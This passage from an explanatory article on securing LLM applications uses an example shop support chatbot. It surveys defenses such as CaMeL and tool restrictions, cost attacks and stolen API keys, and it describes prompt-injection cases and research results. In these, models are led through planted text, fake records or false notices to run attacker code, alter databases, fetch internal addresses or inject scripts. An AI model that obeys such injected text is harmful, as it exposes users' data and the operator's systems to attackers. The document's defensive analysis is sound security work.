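| Context minimization | The handler deletes the customer's message before the model writes the final answer | The answer may fit the question less well |

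"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests the action-selector and context-minimization patterns for its example of a furniture chatbot. Both give up flexibility that a general assistant would need, but a support chatbot usually has only a few tasks. The paper also recommends asking users to confirm sensitive actions, but warns that tired users approve unsafe ones.

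CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, combines several of these ideas. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, processes untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

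Suppose a buyer asks the support page for a refund and the product title contains hostile instructions. Only the quarantined model reads the title, not the privileged one. The quarantined model might return the wrong order number, but the interpreter has recorded that the number came from untrusted text and can block the refund. This protects the buyer from the seller, but not the shop from a dishonest buyer, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. The handler still needs its own checks on who owns the order and when it arrived.

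### What the stronger designs cost

According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. In later tests, the drop was much larger. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with its own new system and with Progent, which restricts tool calls to those a policy allows. Its figures and those of Ma and colleagues for GPT-4o-mini show the trade-off between security and task completion.

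| Defense | Source | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Ma and colleagues | 0% fixed, 28.0% adaptive | Down by a quarter to a half |
| DRIFT, which restricts tool calls | Ma and colleagues | 2.6% fixed, 6.4% adaptive | Down 18 percentage points |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| SecureClaw | *SecureClaw* | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

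SecureClaw's developers ran the last three tests themselves, so their own system's good result deserves some caution. But Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective defense overall and that it reduced task completion the most on four of their five models. *ToolFence* (2026) adds that CaMeL is much slower than filters or prompt labels, because a single task may require several model calls and repeated attempts to write a working program.

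Part of the gap between 77% and 30% may come from differences in models and setup. CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before any tool has run, so it must be given the format of the tool results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit this format and that CaMeL needs it to be reasonably useful. A shop that wrote its own order and refund tools could easily add the format to their descriptions.

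CaMeL's protection also depends on the policies that developers write. In the tests of hostile text posing as data, 23.1% of attacks succeeded with normal policies and none with strict ones. The strict version also tracks cases where untrusted text affects a choice in the program without being copied. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The paper reports that a newer design, Randori, achieves nearly perfect security without this drop in completed tasks.

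Even a well-designed system has little to enforce when a user's request lets outside text choose the action. If a user asks an assistant to read a file and do whatever it says, the file's author decides what happens, and CaMeL's developers exclude this kind of attack from the threats it covers. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents without defenses. On GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task and 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to outside content. A support page can avoid much of this risk by having customers select their order and problem type from a menu, as they did before the shop added the model.

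## What happens when the application acts on the model's output?

A prompt injection does little harm until the application acts on the model's output. The attacker's text starts at a source, such as the shop's message box or a seller's product title. The handler puts it in a prompt, the text influences the model's output, and code passes that output to a sink, such as a browser or a database.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model can take part in such a chain. It can write code or a query that another program runs. It can choose a tool or fill in the details of a tool call. Or it can produce output that later code displays or parses unsafely.

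### Why checking the input isn't enough

Suppose the shop rejects any message that contains HTML tags or database commands. On the old support page, which had no model, this filter would have been crude but somewhat useful, because an attacker had to put the tags or commands in the message. With a model, the attacker can describe the desired result in plain English and let the model write the code.

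The attacker can also disguise the dangerous text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a 2024 case in which the researcher Johann Rehberger gave DeepSeek's chat model an encoded string and asked for the decoded text. The model's answer was HTML containing a script, and the chat page ran the script, which could read the token that kept the user logged in. A filter checking the input for script tags would have missed the script because the encoded string contained only letters and digits.

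Developers could update the filter to decode that format, but the attacker could switch to another one or split the text between a message and a stored record. The application therefore has to check the output just before it reaches the sink. The final text and the characters that are dangerous in that sink are both known only at that point. For example, a sentence that is harmless in an email may break a database command.

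### Code written by the model

The LangChain framework once included a component for math questions. It asked a model to turn a question into Python code, ran the code and returned the answer. According to NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, a user could instead tell the model to repeat some code exactly, and the component would run that code on the server. Its developers had assumed that the prompt template would keep the model to math, so they added no other safeguard between the user's input and the Python interpreter.

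This flaw is CVE-2023-29374. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) dates the advisory to April 5, 2023, about two months after the first public report. NVIDIA tested the flaw with text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. A current model might refuse to copy obviously hostile code, but the component would still have run any code the model produced.

Langroid, another Python framework, had a similar flaw two years later. One of its agents answers questions about a collection of documents, and the model's plan for answering can include a calculation. Langroid passed the calculation to a function that evaluates expressions, so an attacker who influenced the plan could run commands on the host. NVD's *CVE-2025-46725 Detail* reports that version 0.53.15 sanitizes the expression to stop "the most common attack vectors" and adds warnings to the documentation.

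Langroid added a similar filter to a related agent that works with tables, but researchers bypassed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) describes a bypass, published in February, that combined permitted operations to reach forbidden ones. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) described an escape from the restricted environment in which Langroid evaluated expressions. The developers had removed the program's local variables but left Python's built-in functions available.

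Template engines are a less obvious way to run code. Websites use them to fill values into pages, and some can also evaluate expressions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that gave the model's response to the engine as the template itself, rather than as a value to insert into a template. An attacker who got the model to output template code could run commands on the server.

### Flowise's CSV agent

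Flowise is an open-source tool for building language model applications by connecting boxes on a screen. One box, the CSV Agent, lets visitors ask questions about a spreadsheet. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, a program that reports vulnerabilities to software makers, analyzes how the CSV Agent works.

When a visitor asks a question, the agent reads the file's column names and data types and puts them in a prompt. The prompt instructs the model to reply only with Python code that answers the question, forbids file and system operations, and warns that the application will reject code containing them. The visitor's question comes last. A function then compares the model's code with a list of forbidden patterns. If nothing matches, Flowise runs the code on its server.

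Flowise had two protections, an instruction to the model and a blocklist, and an attacker could get past both. Prompt injection could make the model ignore the instruction. The blocklist matched only particular ways of writing a forbidden operation, and there are usually several others in Python. The code didn't run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to the rest of the machine, so code that passed the blocklist could run operating system commands. The attacker only had to send a question to an application that used the agent, without logging in.

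GitLab published this advisory on April 21, 2026 and lists version 3.1.0 as the fix. Two days later, the Zero Day Initiative reported another flaw in the same agent, CVE-2026-70477, according to the timeline in its *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The researchers had tested version 3.1.1, where a model-written script could again pass the blocklist and run outside a sandbox, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) explains. Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.3. GitLab rates the second attack as more complex than the first but still gives it a severity of 9 out of 10.

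The April advisory attributes the problem to the lack of a sandbox, while the later one attributes it to insufficient cleaning of the untrusted text that goes into the prompt. The April explanation is more useful to a developer, because no known way of cleaning a question guarantees that the resulting code is safe.

Version 3.1.3 also fixed two flaws in the CSV Agent that don't depend on a model's output. OSV's *CVE-2026-69256* describes one in which a logged-in user could put a dangerous function from a permitted library into a settings field. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69264* describes the other, in which a user could plant code in the agent's file setting, and Flowise would run it the next time anyone sent a request. Both are LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, although they are in the same component as CVE-2026-70477.

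### Database queries written by the model

Many applications let users question a database in ordinary language. The model writes a query in SQL (the standard database language), the application runs it, and the model turns the results into an answer. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a job-listing site with such a chatbot, using LangChain and GPT-3.5. They let the chatbot's database connection read and change every table.

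With LangChain's standard prompt, the researchers simply asked the chatbot to delete a table, change a user's phone number or list all users, and each attack succeeded in all 30 trials. They then added a rule against changing data, and the model refused a simple request to ignore it. But the attack again succeeded every time when they included a fake record showing that the model had already carried out the command.

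A privacy rule failed too. The prompt gave the logged-in user's ID number and forbade queries about anyone else. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that returned nothing, but when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model left the restriction out of its query.

In one indirect attack, the attacker put hostile text in a job description. When another user asked about the available jobs, the chatbot read the description, changed a third person's email address to the attacker's, and answered the question as usual. The attacker could use the new address to take over the account. This attack required a version of the chatbot that could run several queries per question, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with GPT-4.

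These models are now very old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on models from 2025 and 2026 without success, although they didn't try to improve the attacks. Database permissions matter regardless of the model. If the job site's connection had been read-only, a successful injection could still have exposed users' records but couldn't have changed an email address.

### Tool calls with missing permission checks

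Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also discuss a public report about a customer service chatbot that closely resembles the shop's support page. The chatbot took an order number from the customer's message and passed it to a lookup function, which fetched the order without checking who was asking. A researcher asked about other people's orders and got their email and shipping addresses. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern and the chatbot didn't limit requests, so an attacker could have worked through them one by one.

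The attack hardly needed a prompt injection, because the chatbot carried out a normal task for someone who wasn't entitled to request it. The application didn't check ownership, which is a familiar web flaw, but the model let outsiders reach a function they couldn't call directly.

Website software can have the same problem. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, has an optional AI module that lets an agent use the site's built-in actions as tools. Drupal (2026) disclosed in June that some of these tools did not check permissions correctly. Its second advisory that day, *AI Agents* (2026), covered a tool that loaded site content without sufficient checks. An attacker could exploit either flaw only by talking to an agent that had the affected tool, so many sites with the modules were probably not exposed.

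### Web pages that display the output

In September 2026, Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-84911, a cross-site scripting flaw in the same AI module. The module's chatbot didn't sufficiently clean structured results from an older type of agent setup, so an attacker who could plant a prompt injection in the site's editorial content might get a script into another person's page. Drupal rated the flaw 10 out of 25, describing exploitation as theoretical and the vulnerable configurations as uncommon.

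Drupal had already disclosed two related problems in the module. In December 2025, Drupal (2025) reported that the module didn't sufficiently filter model responses, which exposed sites to injections in user-written content. In June 2026, another Drupal advisory covered previews of model-generated HTML and Markdown. Three advisories in nine months suggest that developers have to find every place where model output becomes part of a page, because fixing one doesn't fix the others.

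Another Drupal module, *AI SEO/GEO Analyzer*, sends a page and its comments to a model, which writes a report on how well the page is likely to do in search results. The module converted the report to HTML and stored it for privileged users without passing it through Drupal's usual filters. A commenter could therefore plant a script that ran in an administrator's browser.

### Parsers that run the text they read

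A tool call reaches the application as text, so code has to convert it into numbers, lists and other values. That code can also be a sink. In August 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) reported a flaw in how vLLM, the model-serving program, parsed tool calls from the Qwen3-Coder model. If the parser didn't recognize a value's type, it passed the text to Python's eval function, which runs any expression it receives.

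A user who got the model to put code in a tool call could therefore run that code on the server. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), the attack required a logged-in user, a server with tool calls enabled and this parser selected, and a value whose type the parser didn't recognize. This flaw depends on the model's output, unlike vLLM flaws that an attacker can exploit without the model.

If the shop had used this parser, its refund checks wouldn't have helped, because the code would have run while vLLM was still parsing the tool call, before the shop's handler could check who owned the order.

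### An experiment with seven models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, published in August 2026, describes eight classes of attack that exploit a conventional web flaw through a model. Five rest on earlier research or public reports, and the researchers constructed the other three by analogy. They tested one of those three, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker can't reach.

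TicketOracle is a website built for the test, with a chatbot that answers questions about concerts. The chatbot has one tool, which fetches any web address the model gives it. The tool runs on the same machine as an administrative service that can list and delete users, so it can connect to that service even though outsiders can't.

The researchers tried four direct attacks. One checked whether a particular service was running, one read user records, one deleted something and reported the result, and one triggered an action that returned no data. In an indirect attack, they planted instructions in a concert review, which the chatbot read when an ordinary user asked about the event. They ran each attack ten times per model in April 2026.

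The tests also included a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. These rules stopped every direct attack on every model, so for direct attacks the table gives only the results without them.

| Model | Direct attacks, no rules (of 40) | Planted review, no rules (of 10) | Planted review, with rules (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
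| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the seven models carried out the deletion in all ten trials. The application was the same each time, so the differences came from the models. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack here, but not in Anthropic's own tests described earlier.

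The rise from 6 to 10 for Llama doesn't prove that the rules made it more vulnerable, because the researchers changed the attack as well as the prompt. For that test, they added a false notice to the review saying that the list of permitted addresses had grown. The ten trials also took place in a single conversation, so earlier answers could affect later ones. Opus 4.6's refusals, for example, got shorter as the trials went on.

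The list of permitted addresses was only text in the prompt. If the application's own code had checked each address, the planted review couldn't have changed the list. The researchers recommend a stricter design, in which the model supplies only an event's identifier and the application builds the address from it.

### The same attack with different powers

Excessive agency affects how much damage a successful injection can do. Suppose a dishonest customer asks the support page to list the addresses on other people's recent orders and to refund order 48213, which belongs to someone else.

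If the model can only write answers, and the handler has given it only this customer's orders, an attacker's message cannot make it reveal other customers' addresses or pay anyone. It might still invent addresses or promise a refund that never arrives. If the model can search every order, the same message can expose other customers' home addresses, and the attacker can keep asking for more. If it can also issue refunds without further checks, the shop loses money.

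The shop may have good reasons for giving the model each of these powers. The model has to search for the order when a customer has lost the order number, but the search tool needs access only to that customer's orders. The refund tool doesn't need to accept an amount from the model, because the handler can take the price from the database. The shop could also let the model issue small refunds and send larger ones to an employee.

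Include Security and *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) both advise developers to assume that attackers may control the model and to choose its tools with that in mind.

### Counting the routes

The number of possible routes from a source to a sink grows quickly. Suppose the support page starts with two sources of untrusted text, customers' messages and the free text in order records, and one sink, the web page that displays the answer. There are then two routes.

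The shop later adds customers' photos, incoming emails and saved summaries of old complaints, which brings it to five sources. It also lets the model's output reach the refund system, a database query and outgoing emails, which brings it to four sinks. Each source could in principle affect each sink, so the shop now has 5 × 4 = 20 routes to consider, ten times as many as before.

An attacker could exploit at most twenty source-to-sink pairs, provided the shop has listed every source and sink, including tool results that return to the model as new input. The actual number may be lower. Some sources may never share a model call with some sinks, as when photos go to a separate model that has no tools. A component may also pass on only a yes or no, or code at a sink may reject every harmful value.

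The number of routes also doesn't equal the number of flaws. If the web page displays model output without encoding it, that one mistake opens five routes, and encoding the output closes all five. Protecting the four sinks takes much less work than checking twenty routes separately.

### Matching the defense to the sink

Each kind of sink needs its own protection, and most of these protections are older than language models.

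| Sink | Main defense | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Encode the output so that the browser treats it as text, or allow only a few harmless tags | False statements in the text |
| Database | Use parameterized queries written by developers | Queries that fetch another user's records, if the model supplies the user's identity |
| Code interpreter | Run the code in a sandbox without secrets or network access | Misuse of any data inside the sandbox |
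| Outgoing web request | Allow only listed addresses, and enforce the list in code and on the network | A permitted service that forwards data, as Teams did in EchoLeak |
| Tool that reads or changes data | Apply the requesting user's permissions, and require human approval for costly actions | Harm within the user's own permissions |
| Structured-output parser | Use a parser that can only return data, then check each value | Valid values that are wrong |

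A parameterized query protects a database when the model supplies only a value, such as a product name. It doesn't help much when the model writes the whole query, because the attacker can then influence the command itself. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that restricting an agent to queries written in advance forces developers to predict all the data the agent will need. If that is too restrictive for an application, the model should at least have a read-only connection restricted to certain tables. Pedro and colleagues also suggest rewriting each query before it runs, which could limit the results to the logged-in user's rows.

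The requesting user's permissions stop a customer from reaching somebody else's order, but they don't protect a buyer from an outside seller's injection. NVIDIA therefore recommends the stricter rule of giving each action the lowest privilege held by anyone who contributed to the prompt. On the support page, an outside seller's product title in the prompt would then block refunds, since sellers can't issue them. The shop would have to keep such titles out of the prompt that leads to a refund, or it would reject many honest requests.

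Human approval works only if the person can judge the action and has a reason to refuse a bad one. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends letting users review generated queries in critical fields such as finance, which makes sense for an analyst but not for most of the shop's customers. A customer's approval also can't protect the shop from that customer, so an employee has to approve doubtful refunds. The approval screen should take the order number and amount from the tool call itself, because a model under an attacker's influence may describe the action falsely.

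Developers can't yet rely on AI agents to repair these flaws. Ma, Rong and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agents and models, and 16 of them fixed no flaws in at least one category. The hardest categories were generated queries, tool calls and displayed output. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. A patch can stop an attack by disabling the feature, but a useful patch has to block harmful output and still let the application act on the rest.

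## How can model calls run up costs or cut off service?

Most steps in a request handler cost so little that developers rarely think about the price. Looking up an order in the shop's own database for the support page usually takes a few milliseconds and adds nothing noticeable to the shop's bills. A model call often takes several seconds, and the provider charges for every token in the prompt and the answer. Providers also limit how much each customer can use in a given time. Datadog points out that an organization's applications may all share one quota. A flood of messages to the support page could therefore also break the shop's product search if both use the same account.

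An attacker can run up costs or cut off service without stealing data or triggering a refund. This risk, called unbounded consumption, rose from tenth to sixth place in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

### How one message becomes many tokens

A customer can make a prompt longer by sending more text. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. If the shop lets customers attach documents, one attachment could be much longer than the rest of the prompt. It could also raise the price of every token, because Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

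Chains of tool calls add up faster. A model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the handler usually sends the whole history again each time, including every tool result so far. Some providers store the history themselves but still bill for it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the first prompt has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens, and the handler makes N model calls, the total input is

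N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

Suppose the shop's first prompt has 9,000 tokens and each order record adds 2,000. By the twelfth call, the prompt has grown to 31,000 tokens and the shop has paid for 240,000 in all. With 24 calls the total would be 768,000, so doubling the number of calls more than triples the input. A customer could cause the 12 calls without prompt injection by making an unusual request, such as asking the page to check their last 11 orders for delays, if the model looks up one order at a time.

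Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Users rarely see this text, but providers bill for it as output, and Anthropic's current models cost five times as much per output token as per input token. A question with a one-sentence answer can therefore be expensive.

Retries at several layers can multiply the number of calls. Suppose the provider's SDK tries a failing call three times, the agent framework runs that step three times, and the handler runs the framework three times. One failing step then causes up to 27 calls, and the shop's developers might have written only one of the three loops.

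### What an attack could cost in an hour

The following example is illustrative. An attacker sends the support page 1,000 requests in an hour, and each one causes the 12 model calls described above. The shop's total is 1,000 × 12 × 20,000 = 240 million input tokens. At Anthropic's list prices in November 2026, it would pay these amounts before any output or discounts:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost per request | Cost per hour |
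|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.024 | $24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.48 | $480 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.96 | $960 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $1.92 | $1,920 |

If each call also produced 500 tokens of output, the Sonnet bill would rise by $60. Caching could lower the bill a lot, because providers give a discount when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price for such text on Sonnet 5.5. But Datadog found that 28% of calls to models that support caching used any cached input. Calls often miss the cache because developers put text that changes with each request too early in the prompt.

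Sending the requests costs the attacker almost nothing. A script on an old laptop can easily send one message every 3.6 seconds, and if each message is a kilobyte, an hour's traffic is about a megabyte. But the attacker doesn't receive the money the shop loses, so the attack mostly makes sense for someone who wants to hurt the shop, such as a rival or an extortionist.

A limit on the number of requests doesn't solve the problem, because some requests cost far more than others. A customer's short question might lead to a single call of 2,000 tokens, which costs 0.4 cents on Sonnet 5.5. Each of the attacker's requests costs 120 times as much. If the shop allows 1,000 requests an hour, its hourly bill could range from $4 to $480. To keep the worst case down to $4, it would have to allow only eight requests an hour, which would shut out most of its customers. A limit per account works better,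 but an attacker with 50 accounts could still run up the $480 bill by sending 20 messages an hour from each.

### Attacks that researchers have measured

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested an indirect attack on reasoning models. They added a puzzle to a document that the model would retrieve, along with a reason to solve it and instructions to keep it out of the answer. Puzzles with many small steps that the model could check worked best, because they led to more reasoning than problems that people find very hard.

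On questions about short passages, the attack raised the average number of reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's o1 from 160 to 7,440, or 46 times as many. The model still answered every question correctly. The ratio is so high partly because the questions were easy and normally took few tokens. On another set of questions, the attack raised the number 13-fold, from 570 to 7,150.

Newer models weren't more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, that is about 20 cents of reasoning per answer. If the support page retrieved product descriptions, an outside seller could plant such a puzzle in one, and the shop would pay for the extra reasoning whenever a buyer asked about the product. The buyer might notice only a delay. Kumar and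 colleagues also tried three filters for hostile prompts, and none flagged the attack.

Zhang and colleagues studied attacks through an outside service that the application already uses, such as a parcel tracker for the shop. The attacker controls the service's results and fills them with padding and reasons to request another page. Across 69 attack sessions with known prices, the average cost was 82 cents and the highest was $3.40. None of the nine normal sessions cost more than 2.5 cents, but they involved a different task, so the comparison is rough. When attacks and normal sessions both lasted four rounds, the attacks cost at most 31% more. This suggests that the large bills came mainly from keeping the model running for more rounds.

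Limiting the length of each answer doesn't limit how much a model writes over a whole task. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a malicious tool server got models to write out long lists at every step of a chain. No single answer could exceed 16,384 tokens, but Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens on tasks that normally took 87. On another set of tasks, the attack worked on Llama 3.3 70B and the model still did what the user wanted 96.2% of the time, so the user might have had no reason to suspect a problem.

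### When the quota runs out

In February 2026, 5% of the model calls in Datadog's data failed, and 60% of those failures occurred because the caller had exceeded a rate limit. In March, 2% of calls failed, and rate limits caused almost a third of those failures, or nearly 8.4 million errors. About 3% of all calls therefore hit a limit in February, and less than 1% did in March.

These were ordinary capacity failures, not attacks, and they show only that shared quotas do run out. Datadog attributes them to providers' limited capacity and warns that bursts of requests and long agent loops can use up a quota unpredictably. Retries make a shortage worse because an application sends more calls when its calls fail.

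A company that runs its own model doesn't pay by the token, but its hardware has limited capacity. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts that cause very long reasoning. They simulated a service where 10% of requests were malicious and answers could be up to about 32,000 tokens long. The malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and setting, since Kumar and colleagues got only a 12% increase in reasoning when they tried this method on o1.

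### Stolen keys

An application identifies itself to the model provider with an API key. Anyone who obtains the key can call the model directly at the owner's expense, bypassing any limits in the application's request handler.

In February 2026, someone used a Mexican startup's Gemini API key to run up $82,314 in charges in two days, Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* reports. The company had three developers and normally spent about $180 a month. The account comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers, who feared bankruptcy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. A thief can also use up the owner's quota, so that legitimate calls fail, as heise online's *Google's unprotected API keys a security and cost risk* points out.

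It isn't clear how the thief got this key, but Willison (2026) describes one way that Google keys became exposed. Google designed its Maps keys to be public, because websites embed them in their pages, but Gemini accepts the same keys. If a developer later turned on Gemini in the same project, any visitor could copy the key and use it to make billable model calls. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a small Brazilian tire shop reports more than 600,000 Gemini calls on a key from 2021. Its card was charged $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending. According to the post, Google was requiring customers to restrict such keys by June 19, 2026.

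Automatic detection may come too late to prevent a large bill. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026) describes a project that had been idle for months before its use spiked for about 40 minutes. Google suspended the project soon afterward, but the spike had already cost about $6,000.

### Limits on tokens, steps and spending

The shop can start with a token budget for each customer. The handler has to check the budget before every model call, because a single request can trigger many calls. For example, a budget of 100,000 input tokens a day would cover 50 short questions of 2,000 tokens each, but would stop the attacker's first request after six of its 12 calls. On Sonnet 5.5, each account could cost the shop at most 20 cents a day in input tokens, so an attacker with 50 accounts could cost it at most $10 a day.

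The handler should also limit the number of model calls and tool calls per request, but a strict limit can interrupt legitimate tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested a combination of limits on prompt size, prompt growth, tool calls and spending. Together these stopped all 41 recorded attacks, though a live attacker could have adapted to the defense. The limit of five tool-call rounds in a row also interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers made that limit depend on how fast the prompt was growing, it interrupted none of them. A strict limit is less of a problem for a support page than for a general assistant, because few customers need a long chain of calls.

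Spending limits involve a similar tradeoff. With a fixed limit of 10 cents per task, an agent in the same study completed 13 of 24 tasks. On nine of the other 11, it hit the limit when the task was 90% done. The agent completed 22 tasks under a second version of the limit, which could release up to 16 cents as it made verified progress. The second version also let the agent spend more, so the test doesn't show whether checking progress helped.

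Shortening the history saves money without ending the task. When Zhang and colleagues deleted old tool results, agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on those results. Replacing the results with short summaries written by ordinary code raised this to 10 or 11, depending on the provider.

The shop shouldn't rely on its tool suppliers to set these limits. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 public code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. They found a relevant safeguard in 17, and only one of those limited cost. The maintainers of one software kit for the protocol replied that the application should control what goes back to the model.

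A timeout keeps a slow call from tying up the handler. When the timeout expires, the handler should also cancel the call so that the provider doesn't finish the answer and bill for it. For reasoning models, the developer can often set how much effort the model uses. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing this setting on the user's question alone, because retrieved text could be hostile. That protects the shop from a puzzle an outside seller puts in the retrieved text, but a dishonest customer can still raise the effort by asking a hard question.

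The shop needs a spending cap that the provider enforces to limit the damage from a stolen key. The cap has to block further calls, since an email alert could easily go unread for 40 minutes. But a cap on the whole account also lets an attacker cause an outage. An attacker who uses up the day's budget by nine in the morning cuts off the model for every customer until midnight. Each customer's budget should therefore be far below the overall cap, and the product search should have its own key and quota.

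When a limit stops a model call, the page still has to do something useful. Datadog recommends queues, increasing delays between retries, and spare capacity, such as a second provider. OWASP advises developers to keep part of a service working under heavy load. The shop could use its old support page, which can still refund a late parcel without a model. That page costs almost nothing to run during an attack, although an employee has to read the messages.

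## Are these flaws new, or familiar ones in new software?

Many of the attacks described so far cause damage that web developers knew well before language models existed. Flowise ran an attacker's code on its server, Drupal's chatbot could put an attacker's script in someone else's page, and a customer service chatbot looked up orders without checking who was asking. One view is therefore that these are ordinary weaknesses in new software, and ordinary security practice can deal with them.

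The opposing view is that model calls create a distinct class of vulnerability, because a reviewer can no longer trace the attacker's text through the code from input to sink.

If these flaws are familiar ones, the shop's existing scanners and coding rules should catch most of them, but if they are new, it needs tests that those tools don't provide. Several research teams have read vulnerability records one at a time, so there is some evidence for assessing either view.

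### Does the attack need a model?

Ma, Rong and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used with language models. They took the list of components from Huntr, a platform that pays researchers to find flaws in AI software, and looked up each one in three vulnerability databases. They then read the descriptions, sample attacks and patches to work out how each attack works.

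The main difference between LLM-in-the-loop and LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities is that only attacks on the first kind depend on a model. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing the model with a program that always answers "hello". The refund attack on the support page would stop working, but the deserialization attack on vLLM would still work.

Of the 116 vulnerabilities in the revised version of the study, 41 need a model and 75 don't. In 20 of the 41, the application runs code that the model wrote. In seven, it runs a database query from the model, and in another seven, the model's output selects or fills in a privileged tool call. In four, the application displays the output unsafely, and the last three involve the code that parses the output or passes it to other functions.

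Of the 41 flaws, 27 (65.9%) are injection or code execution weaknesses, and 21 (51.2%) are rated critical. The critical share is higher than in other groups of flaws in every comparison, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the difference.

The 41 flaws that need a model make up 35% of the collection, but that share can't be generalized to all AI software. The 116 cases in the collection all have working tests, so they aren't a representative sample of the 2,888. The first version of the paper reported that 205 vulnerabilities in the full set, or 7%, involved a model. It used a looser definition, which included any flaw where the model was the attacker's way in, passed the attack along, or was itself the target.

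The share is even lower in a collection of library flaws. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and applications, and found 1,229 known vulnerabilities in the libraries these applications used directly or indirectly. According to Ma, Rong and colleagues, only 11 of those need a model. An application with a language model still has to read files, process data and handle network requests, and the libraries for those jobs have their own flaws.

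Much of this vulnerable code is also old. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined 890 vulnerabilities in the packages behind 52 open-source language models. Half of them had existed for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them, so about half must date from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT came out.

### A maximum-severity flaw that needs no model

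Prompty is an open-source Microsoft project for storing prompts in files. A .prompty file contains a prompt and some settings, and the prompt's text can have blanks for the application to fill in, such as a customer's name. One version of the software, the @prompty/core package, filled in these blanks with a template engine called Nunjucks.

In July 2026, Microsoft disclosed that the engine gave templates unrestricted access to JavaScript's internal properties. A hostile template could use them to run code with all the privileges of the application. Wiz's *GHSA-w28w-gp39-m4p6* (2026) reproduces the advisory. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73299* (2026), a copy of the flaw's official CVE record, lists its severity as 10 out of 10 and its weakness types as code injection and template injection.

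To exploit CVE-2026-73299, an attacker has to get the application to load a hostile file, perhaps by publishing it in a repository that developers copy from. Antipov (2026) points out in *10 из 10 по CVSS* that typing a hostile message to the model isn't enough. The attacker's code runs while the application is still preparing the prompt, so the model may never receive anything. This makes the flaw an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability, even though the affected package exists only to handle prompts. A search for critical AI vulnerabilities would probably still return it.

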